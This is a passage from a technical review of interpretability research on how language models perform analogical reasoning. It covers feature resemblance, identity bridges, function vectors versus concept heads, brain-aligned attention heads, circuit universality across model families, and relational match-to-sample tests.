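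The researchers computed the energy of the entities' vectors in each layer and used the logit lens to track the answer. In both models, energy fell in the later layers while the probability of "7" rose. Llama models showed the same pattern. With more entities in the prompt, the probability peaked in later layers.

The vectors may have become more similar for a simpler reason. A language model's late layers prepare its prediction of the next token, and in this prompt counterparts come before the same kind of token. The entities e3 and e7 precede a full stop, e2 and e4 precede a comma, and e1 and e6 precede the relations "a" and "b". The model could also find the answer by order of mention, since e3 and e7 both come last in their sets. Writing the second set as "e6 b e7, e6 a e4" would remove both cues without changing the answer.

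A test on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies, used natural language instead of artificial prompts. Gemma 2-9B had to choose the pair of words with the same relation as a given pair. The energy between the given pair and the correct option fell across the model's layers, and the probability of the correct option rose afterwards. Also computing the energy for the wrong options would show whether the correct pair moves closer because of its relation or all the pairs in a question become more similar.

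In the small models, training aligns the embeddings, and they stay aligned for every later question. If the alignment in Gemma is real, it arises differently, because it has to form in the layers while the model reads the prompt.

### Inheriting a property from something similar

In the family task, the model learns every relation in both sets and only has to name the counterpart. People usually want more from an analogy. They use what they know about one thing to infer something new about another. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied this kind of inference with facts such as these:

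```
chair  is used for        resting      similarity (training)
sofa   is used for        resting      similarity (training)
sofa   is classified as   furniture    attribution (training)
chair  is classified as   ?            test
```

The chair and the sofa share one property, so the model should infer that they share another. Xu and colleagues count the answer "furniture" as a success, whether or not it is true, because it transfers the sofa's property to the chair. The model has to draw this inference from its weights, because the test question doesn't repeat any training facts.

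They proved that training can produce such transfer in a very simple transformer. The model takes two tokens as input, an entity and a relation. An attention layer mixes their vectors and multiplies the result by a value matrix *V*, and a final linear layer turns this into scores for the possible answers.

The proof depends on how training changes *V*. Early in training, each example moves the entity's value vector a small step towards the output weights for the right answer. The vectors for "chair" and "sofa" both move towards "resting", so they become similar. When the final layer is then trained to answer "furniture" for the sofa, it gives the same answer for the chair because the two vectors are almost the same. This mechanism is called feature resemblance.

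A rough calculation shows how similar the vectors become when the model trains on all the facts together. Suppose that the output weights *w* for "resting" and "furniture" are perpendicular and of equal length, that the starting vectors are negligible, and that each similarity fact occurs κ times as often as the attribution fact. Then

$$V x_{\text{chair}} \propto \kappa\, w_{\text{resting}} \qquad V x_{\text{sofa}} \propto \kappa\, w_{\text{resting}} + w_{\text{furniture}}$$

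and the cosine similarity between them is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 + 1}}$$

This is 0.71 for κ = 1, 0.95 for κ = 3 and 0.98 for κ = 5. Xu and colleagues measured 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94 in trained one-layer models, so the simple picture is approximately right. Their proof requires κ to be large, but the models transferred the property every time even when κ was 1.

### Why the order of the facts matters

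If the model learns the facts in two phases, the result depends on which ones it learns first. When it learns both similarity facts in the first phase, "chair" and "sofa" move towards the same output weights. When it then learns the sofa's category in the second phase, the category transfers to "chair".

In the other order, the model first learns that the chair is for resting and the sofa is furniture. The vectors for the chair and the sofa move towards different output weights and end up nearly perpendicular. When the model later learns that the sofa is also for resting, it can fit this fact by changing its final layer, without making the two vectors similar. It can then reproduce all three facts but can't transfer the category "furniture" from the sofa to the chair. Xu and colleagues proved that the model's success rate on this transfer stays at chance, which is 1% with 100 possible answers.

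The proof almost guarantees this failure because it freezes the attention layer in the second phase, so vectors that are already perpendicular stay that way. However, the researchers also trained a one-layer model and a small GPT-2 from scratch without freezing anything. When similarity was taught last, the vectors in both models reached a cosine similarity of about 0.43, but the success rate was still below 1%. So the order matters even when training can still change the vectors.

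They also fine-tuned three pretrained models on everyday facts, written by Gemini 3 Pro, about things such as chairs, sofas and insects. The table gives the cosine similarity of the two entities and the success rate:

| Model | All facts together | Attribution last | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from scratch | 0.995 / 100% | 0.80 / 100% | 0.43 / 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 0.82 / 73% | 0.80 / 86% | 0.64 / 53% |
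| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.85 / 85% | 0.80 / 72% | 0.75 / 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.38 / 84% | 0.38 / 75% | 0.27 / 34% |

Every model did worst when it learned the similarity last, but this order no longer prevented transfer. Pretrained models have probably already learned that a chair is furniture, which could explain some of the successes. Testing with invented objects and categories would rule this out.

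Forgetting could also explain part of the difference. In the last column, the model learns the sofa's category early and then trains on other facts. If that later training erases the category, the model has nothing to transfer. Testing the model on the sofa's category at the end of training would show whether it had forgotten the category or failed to draw the analogy.

The similarities don't track success closely either. Llama's vectors were slightly more similar when it learned all the facts together than when it learned the attribution last, yet its success rate was 13 points lower. For Qwen-3-8B, the similarity of the complete vectors separated the three conditions less clearly, so Xu and colleagues used only the strongest 20% of MLP activations at the relation words. This is reasonable, since much of a complete vector is irrelevant to the task, but a measure chosen after another failed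 is weaker evidence. A direct intervention, such as making the two vectors less similar and checking whether the transfer stops, would be more convincing than any of these comparisons.

### Identity bridges

The same theory also explains two-step questions. Suppose a model learns that the author of *1984* is Orwell and that Orwell was born in 1903. If it is given *1984* and asked for a birth year, it should answer "1903". Xu and colleagues treat this as an analogy in which the book inherits the birth year from its author. This only works if the vectors for *1984* and "Orwell" are similar. Learning the two facts doesn't make them similar, because learning the first moves the vector for *1984* towards the output weights for "Orwell", while learning the second moves the vector for "Orwell" towards the output weights for "1903".

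The model represents Orwell in two ways, with one vector when his name is the input and other weights when it is the answer. Nothing in the two facts indicates that both refer to the same person. Adding a training example of the form "Orwell is Orwell", which the researchers call an identity bridge, solves this problem. It moves the input vector for "Orwell" towards the output weights for "Orwell", where *1984* already is.

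In a GPT-2 trained from scratch, adding identity bridges raised the similarity between the first and middle entities from 0.02 to 0.96 and raised success on two-step questions from 0% to 99.7%. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes the same remedy. Its activation patching experiments showed that without the bridge, the middle entity didn't connect the two steps for new combinations.

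In the simple model, Xu and colleagues proved that two-step reasoning fails without the bridge. This result doesn't automatically apply to large language models, which have seen the same names many times as both inputs and outputs. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* calls it trivial for a well-trained model to equate a name as an input with the same name as an output. A missing bridge is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on authors' years of birth that Khandelwal and Pavlick reported for Llama 3 3B.

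### What the proofs assume

Besides two-token inputs and a single attention layer, the proofs assume that all embeddings start out perpendicular, so no two entities are similar before training. In a pretrained model, "chair" and "sofa" are already close. The proofs also require vectors with very many dimensions, small starting weights and a small learning rate, and they train the attention layer and the final layer one after the other. The researchers found the same pattern when they instead trained a one-layer model all at once, with a nonlinear step added.

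The proof for deeper networks covers only stacks of matrices with no attention or nonlinear steps. It shows that inputs with the same correct answer become more similar from layer to layer, apart from small deviations. A GPT-2 trained on similar data behaved the same way. These results make the simpler explanation of the Gemma result more plausible, since e3 and e7 are both followed by a full stop and so have the same correct next token.

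### Two meanings of "analogy"

The two groups use "analogy" for different parts of the process. Minegishi and colleagues test whether a model can find which entity corresponds to which, and Xu and colleagues test whether it can transfer a property from one entity to another once the two are similar. In Gentner's theory, a full analogy needs both.

They also differ in what makes two things correspond. The chair and the sofa correspond because the same question about each has the same answer, "resting". Beth and Eve have different mothers, Alice and Daisy, so only the relations match, which is closer to Gentner's definition. Xu and colleagues say their definition also covers proportional analogies if each pair of words counts as one entity, but their experiments compare single things.

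For the same reason, feature resemblance doesn't explain how the two families become aligned. Training on "Beth mother" and "Eve mother" moves Beth and Eve towards different output weights, so they don't become similar the way the chair and the sofa do. The output weights for Alice and Daisy would have to be similar first, and that similarity would also need an explanation. Minegishi and colleagues show that alignment appears, but they don't derive it from the way training changes the vectors.

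Feature resemblance also cannot distinguish relevant properties from irrelevant ones. If the chair's vector is almost the same as the sofa's, the model will attribute to the chair everything it learns about the sofa, including, wrongly, that it seats three people.

One experiment could combine the two tasks. After a model has learned to match the families, researchers could teach it a new relation in the first family, such as who taught Beth to swim, and then ask who taught Eve. The right answer would be the counterpart of Beth's teacher. A model that only represented Beth and Eve similarly would name Beth's teacher instead.

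### How much the attention heads do

In the family task, the only head brings the source entity to the mapping token without comparing the families or identifying anyone's role. The embeddings determine whether the addition then gives the right answer.

In the proofs about feature resemblance, attention weights only determine how the model mixes the entity with the relation. The similarity develops in the value matrix, which is part of the attention layer but affects what a head passes on, not where it attends. For the larger models, Xu and colleagues measured vectors at the end of the network or activations in the MLPs, so those results don't show whether particular heads are involved.

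The heads that Yang and colleagues found for ABA patterns have a much larger role. Training can align Beth with Eve because their relations stay the same in every example, but "lamp" and "stone" correspond in only some prompts. The model therefore has to compare them as it processes each prompt, and only attention can combine information from different words.

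## Do the same heads do the job when the question or the model changes?

Researchers found most of these heads with one type of prompt, and sometimes in only one model. If a head represents a relation such as "opposite of" in general, it should do so whether the prompt lists word pairs or asks a multiple-choice question, and whether the prompt is in English or French. Most tests of this use function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples.

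### How to make a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method with simple word tasks such as naming opposites. It compares normal prompts with prompts whose answers the researchers have shuffled:

```
normal                 shuffled
hot     →  cold        hot     →  small
big     →  small       big     →  awake
asleep  →  awake       asleep  →  cold
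clean   →  ?           clean   →  ?
```

As in the ABA experiments, the researchers replace one head's output *a* at the last token of a shuffled prompt with that head's average on normal prompts, *ā*. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

$$f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[\text{dirty}] - f(\tilde{p})[\text{dirty}]$$

Here *f*(*p̃*)[dirty] is the probability of "dirty" after the shuffled prompt *p̃*. The researchers average these scores over many prompts and tasks and pick the highest-scoring heads (10 of 448 in GPT-J, 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B). The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

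To test it, they add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Same, with vector | No examples | Same, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

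The figures include only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten normal examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The function vector can't contain the answer to a particular query, because it is an average over prompts with different answers. Adding it in late layers had little effect, which suggests that later parts of the model have to carry out the task. This explains how a single function vector can produce opposites, although adding a fixed vector to a word's vector can't.

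Function vectors also worked on prompts unlike the ones they came from. On 20 templates with other prefixes and separators, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6% to 40% when the prompt contained no examples. In ordinary sentences, the antonym vector made GPT-J complete 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with a correct antonym 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector. Even when the sentence called for a synonym, the vector raised the rate of correct antonyms from 2% to 53%.

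In all these tests, the model had to answer with a word, but researchers have often taken such results to mean that a function vector encodes the relation itself.

### The same relation as a multiple-choice question

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, also tried prompts that call for a letter:

```
open-ended          multiple choice
hot    →  cold      hot    →  (a) wet    (b) cold  (c) loud   (d) old     b
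big    →  small     big    →  (a) small  (b) dark  (c) early  (d) weak    a
clean  →  ?         clean  →  (a) late   (b) thin  (c) dirty  (d) false   ?
```

Earlier work tested opposites, categories and translation in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) added four relations (synonyms, causes and effects, past tenses and plurals) and two Qwen2.5 models. It presented each of the seven relations in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

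The function vectors reflected the type of question more than the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when they came from different relations. Vectors for the same relation were almost perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. The difference remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word instead of its letter.

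Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors don't contain a linear representation of the relation that is the same in every format. However, cosine similarity can easily miss one. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Two relations in one format, and one relation in two formats, would then have these similarities:

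$$\cos_{\text{same format}} = \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9 \qquad \cos_{\text{same relation}} = \frac{1^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.1$$

These values are close to what the researchers found, although in this example the relation part is identical in both formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would show whether the formats share a part.

Patching between formats suggests that the same heads do the job in both. When Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into disrupted English prompts that called for a word, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires the model to find the right option and output its letter.

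### Selecting heads that ignore the format

The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format, using representational similarity analysis. A head's concept score is the rank correlation between the cosine similarities of its outputs on pairs of prompts and a prediction of 1 for pairs that show the same relation and 0 for the rest. Here is an invented example with four prompts, and so six pairs:

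| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposites, open / opposites, choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| categories, open / categories, choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| opposites, open / categories, open | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| opposites, choice / categories, choice | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| opposites, open / categories, choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| opposites, choice / categories, open | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

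Head 1 has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the second column, the highest possible with these six pairs. Head 2 has a correlation of −0.21 because its outputs follow the format.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, usually one to five of them. In the 2025 study, concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Format therefore still affects them, but much less than it affects function vectors.

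The heads with the highest concept scores are mostly not the heads with the highest function-vector scores. The table shows how many heads the two rankings share, and how many two random sets of 100 would share:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

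The leading heads are different, but the top 100 heads in each ranking overlap about three to seven times as much as chance would predict. The two kinds of head also occur at similar depths.

Function-vector heads looked abstract on ABA patterns because their scores correlated strongly with those for symbolic induction. But those prompts all had the same format, so the heads only had to work for different words.

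Some relations had no concept heads. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 70B could name the day after Monday and, less reliably, pick out the letter after a star in a row of symbols, but no head represented "next" or "previous" similarly in both kinds of task. The highest score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. The model may represent these relations in a nonlinear way that the method can't detect. The day after Monday and the letter after a star also may not be examples of one concept.

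### What the two kinds of vector do to an answer

To test whether the vectors affect the answer, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts. These mixed three examples of one relation, such as opposites, with two examples of English-to-French translation. When the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

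| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts encoded the language as well as the relation. The one from multiple-choice prompts encoded the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" each time. When the ambiguous prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish opposite more likely, so they don't simply promote English words.

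This example is a single query, with each vector tested at the layer where it worked best. Across relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects when they didn't. The choice of settings may have favoured the concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model, after searching for the settings that worked best on average across formats. Todd and colleagues had added function vectors without scaling them. Multiplying a function vector by ten also multiplies its format part, which could explain some of the brackets.

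Concept vectors were also much worse at getting a model to do a task when the prompt had no examples. In the 2025 study, function vectors produced the right answer in this setting about 50% of the time in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation that is already present in the prompt.

### Why driving the answer differs from representing the relation

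The right answer depends on both the relation and the format. The opposite of "clean" is "dirty" in English, "sale" in French and "c" in the multiple-choice example. If a head's output were the same in all three cases, other components would have to combine it with information about the format to produce the right answer. A head that already combines the relation with the format can affect the answer more directly.

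Single-head patching favours heads of this second kind. The researchers patch one head at a time into a prompt that no longer shows the relation, so a head scores low if it needs other heads or can only strengthen an existing signal. By contrast, a head can score high on representational similarity even if later layers ignore its output. In the 2025 study, concept vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer.

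Opiełka and colleagues suggest two possibilities but didn't test them. The concept heads might detect a relation and pass it on to the function-vector heads, which then add what the format requires, or they might belong to a separate backup circuit. Researchers could test this by removing the concept heads and checking whether the outputs of the function-vector heads change.

A head can also drive the answer and still be fairly insensitive to how the prompt presents the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is". They used the logit lens to look for words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms, in each head's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average 73% of the heads found for a task were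 the same for both kinds of prompt.

The researchers then copied these heads' average outputs into prompts containing only a query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming currencies, didn't have this effect. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

This is consistent with the multiple-choice results, because the answer was "Tokyo" whether the prompt used instructions or examples, so the heads didn't need to produce a different form of output. The criterion was also loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task on at least 10% of prompts.

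The same head can do different things on different tasks. One head in Yang, Li and colleagues' study favoured words such as "cities" when the task was to name capitals and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which oppose it. The researchers took groups of heads from a rule task in Pythia-410M and tested them on opposites and capitals. The cancellers as a group still opposed the answer, but one of them now had almost no effect.

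### Heads that resemble brain activity

If abstract representations differ from the ones that drive the answer, a head could also resemble human brain activity without contributing much to the task. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight longer patterns related to ABA. One is AAABAAA, which continues with B, so "lamp lamp lamp river lamp lamp lamp" continues with "river".

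In an earlier experiment, people completed such patterns of icons while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG (electrodes on the scalp) and tracked their eye movements. The models completed sequences of words or symbols after seeing three solved examples. The 17 models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy on the main multiple-choice task ranged from 25% to 87.5%.

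For each of the 28 pairs of patterns, the researchers measured how much people's average brain responses differed, using responses recorded at the front of the head in the 600 milliseconds after people fixed their eyes on an item. They then measured how much each attention head's outputs differed for the same pairs. A head's brain score was the correlation between the two sets of differences. They also gave every head a concept score and a function-vector score for this task.

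Brain scores were almost uncorrelated with function-vector scores, averaging 0.017. Their correlation with concept scores averaged 0.10, but it was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models. A head's resemblance to brain activity therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the head drives the answer or represents the pattern.

The researchers then removed heads from the top of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally many random heads:

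| Ranking | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point | Models in which it was worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 function-vector heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

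The function-vector heads had an advantage because the researchers had selected them for their effect on the answer. The result for the concept heads is more informative, because single-head patching on word relations had given little sign that such heads matter. However, 19.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-70B is about 1,000 heads, which probably include many function-vector heads. The random sets also didn't come from the same layers as the selected heads, so some of the difference may be due to depth.

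Many of the heads with the highest brain scores had one of two attention patterns. "Repetition heads" attended to repeated items, such as the A's in AAABAAA, and "novelty heads" attended to the item that occurred only once. In all 17 models, novelty heads attended more to the items people looked at longer. Yet removing them did less damage on average than removing random heads. Llama-3.1-70B still had 63.5% accuracy with 800 of them removed.

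This is a reason not to infer what a head does from where it attends. In five of the eight patterns, the item that occurs only once is also the right answer. The function-vector heads also attended to it, but they mattered far more. It's also impossible to tell from these patterns whether people looked at the item because it was unusual or because it was the answer.

Removing 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points, but the model still represented the pattern, since a classifier could identify it perfectly from the outputs of later concept heads.

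All these comparisons with the brain depend on one average brain signal and only 28 differences between patterns. The signal may reflect how people look at the icons as much as how they reason about them. The comparisons might identify different heads if they used other electrodes or another recording method.

### What makes two circuits the same

Comparing heads across models is harder than comparing them across prompts because head numbers are arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so renumbering the heads doesn't change the sum. Head 5 in one model therefore doesn't correspond to head 5 in another, even if the models differ only in their random starting weights.

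*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which heads in different models can correspond. They can have the same function, lie at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or have similarly arranged weights or activations. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for correspondence and the other similarities as further evidence.

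Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, using nine random starts for each size. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their layers varied. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 on some runs and layer 4 on others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results don't establish that the heads had the same function.

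By these standards, there is fairly good evidence that the heads for ABA patterns correspond across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, because they passed the same functional tests and lay at similar relative depths. But nobody has compared when the three groups form during training.

Good performance alone doesn't show that models share a circuit. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and all six answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to change the answer, then patched individual heads. A score of 1 means that a patch completely restores the original preference between "Yes" and "No":

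| Model | Best head | Relative depth | Score | Second-best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 24, head 5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 17, head 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 22, head 5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 18, head 15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama3-8B | layer 15, head 4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | layer 25, head 8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

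In the Qwen models, the activations for "Yes" and "No" questions separated clearly only after the layer with the best head. In Llama and Gemma, they separated several layers earlier. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads create the signal in Qwen, while in Llama and Gemma many components create it and the best heads only amplify it.

The evidence for this difference is strongest in Gemma, where no head stands out. In Llama, the best head stands out from the second-best more clearly than in any Qwen model, so the case for a distributed circuit there depends on the early separation. The researchers judged separation from plots of the two directions in which the activations varied most. A signal in another direction wouldn't appear in these plots, so Qwen might also have the answer earlier than they suggest. A linear probe on every layer would test this better.

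The Qwen models are also less alike than the depths of their top heads suggest. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B each have a head, found by path patching, that sits a few layers earlier and feeds both top heads. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest listed connection scored only about 0.02, compared with 0.15 and 0.40 in those two models, and it didn't involve the best head.

Function vectors haven't worked in every model family either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they behaved similarly in Qwen3 but failed to make Gemma 3 perform a task without examples. Gemma 3 may still have such heads. Wessel's function vector worked well in Gemma 2-2B only when greatly enlarged, so a failure at one strength may be due to the test rather than the model.

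## What happens when surface similarity points to another answer?

In the ABA problem, "fork" resembles the example no more than "cloud" does. Other analogies are harder because a wrong answer looks more like the example than the right one does. In the story task, for instance, the distractor shares many nouns with the source. A model that picks such an answer may lack a mechanism for finding the relation, or surface similarity may override the one it has.

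### GPT-3 and the altered alphabet

The first evidence came from answers alone. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it. Some of the problems were letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, which is common in training text. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West therefore scrambled the alphabet. This problem uses their new order:

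```
alphabet   xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
example    b f z t   →   b f z n
query      p d i c   →   ?
```

The intended answer is "p d i s", because "s" follows "c" in this alphabet, just as "n" follows "t". Two other answers are tempting. "p d i d" would be right in the ordinary alphabet, and "p d i n" ends in the same letter as the solved example.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test more systematic by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or using an invented alphabet of symbols. They gave the problems to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse than people throughout, and their accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. On harder problems, such as those that also reversed or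 doubled the letters, both people and models did poorly.

Lewis and Mitchell also varied two other tasks from the 2023 study. In a task that used a grid of numbers with a missing cell, they changed the position of that cell, which had always been last in the original problems. In a task that required choosing between two stories, they changed the order of the options.

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
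|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, average over all alphabets | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Number grid, last cell missing | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Number grid, random cell missing | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Stories, analogous story listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, analogous story listed second | 78% | 72% |

The story figures for GPT-4 come from only 18 stories. The grids provide better evidence because the rules stay the same and only the gap moves. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a test grid. When the last cell is missing, the answer is also the next item in the sequence, which is what a symbolic induction head predicts. If GPT-4 relied on such heads, moving the gap would make them much less useful, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine its heads.

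### Analogy or counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that an altered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the model has to convert the letters into positions. The example becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and the query becomes 21 22 23 24 → 21 22 23 25. Language models of the time were bad at counting, so the researchers let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up positions. It then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Matching people was not a high standard, since GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right (58%), judging by the researchers' list of errors.

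Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require letter positions. They argue that a solver only has to know which letter comes next, which GPT-4 could name correctly in every altered alphabet. This is a good answer for problems like the one above, but a weaker one for those in Hodel and West's set that skip a letter. However, naming the next letter is much easier than completing the analogy. The prompt contains the whole alphabet, so an ordinary induction head could find "c" in it and copy the "s" that follows. To complete the analogy, the model must also infer from the example that it should replace only the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

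Some of the improvement in the experiment with code may have come from written reasoning rather than from the ability to count with code. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first.

Wessel gave the open model Gemma 2-2B two solved letter-string examples of the predecessor rule in the ordinary alphabet. The model got the unchanged last letter right every time, but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time. It reliably copied from the query but often failed to apply the relation.

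These models are all small or several years old, and there is little comparable evidence on newer ones. Petersen and colleagues describe a later test by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy, while GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. Donvito and Lieto (2026) write in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that nobody had systematically tested systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

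### A choice between objects and relations

A newer study covers current models and puts the two kinds of similarity in direct conflict. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. (Gouki Minegishi also led the study in which small transformers learned to match two sets of entities.) They used a task from psychology called relational match-to-sample. A problem might contain these four images:

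```
sample 1   blue circles:     small   large   small
sample 2   red triangles:    small   large   small
image A    green squares:    small   large   small
image B    small blue circle, small red triangle, large red triangle
```

The prompt labels both samples "XXX", and the task is to choose which of the other images is also an XXX. Image A is the relational match because it repeats the pattern of sizes with new objects. Image B is the object match because all its objects appear in the samples, but in a different pattern. Each relation combines two identity rules, one for colour (AAA here) and one for size (ABA). The researchers made 729 problems from 25 such combinations and presented each problem twice, with A and B swapped.

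Neither answer is wrong, so the researchers measured how often a model chose the relational match. A rate of 50% can mean that the model guesses or always names the same letter, while a rate well below 50% means that it tends to choose the object match. Young children and apes tend to choose the object match, and people shift to the relational match as they grow up.

| Model | Relational match, direct answer | After reasoning in words |
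|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The largest models always or almost always chose the relation, even when they had to answer immediately. But perfect scores on these patterns didn't always carry over to another version, in which the samples had only their number of objects in common. For example, the samples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, and the choices three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93%, and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4-26B fell to 57%.

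The number of objects in each image also affected the choice. InternVL3-14B chose the relational match 10% of the time when each image contained two objects and 83% of the time when it contained twenty. Small random variations in colour and size made relational matches less common, especially in smaller models, even though every object still belonged to the same colour and size category.

### From objects to relations across the layers

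To see how models choose, Minegishi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the residual stream at the last token of each image, across all six pairs of the four images. A layer that groups the images by relation should represent image A similarly to both samples, while a layer that groups them by object should represent image B similarly to both.

In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the object prediction fitted better in the early layers. The relational prediction overtook it about 45% of the way through the layers in the 4B model and about 30% in the 9B model. In the 0.8B model, the object prediction fitted better throughout. This suggests that the larger models still register the familiar objects but organise the images by their pattern in later layers.

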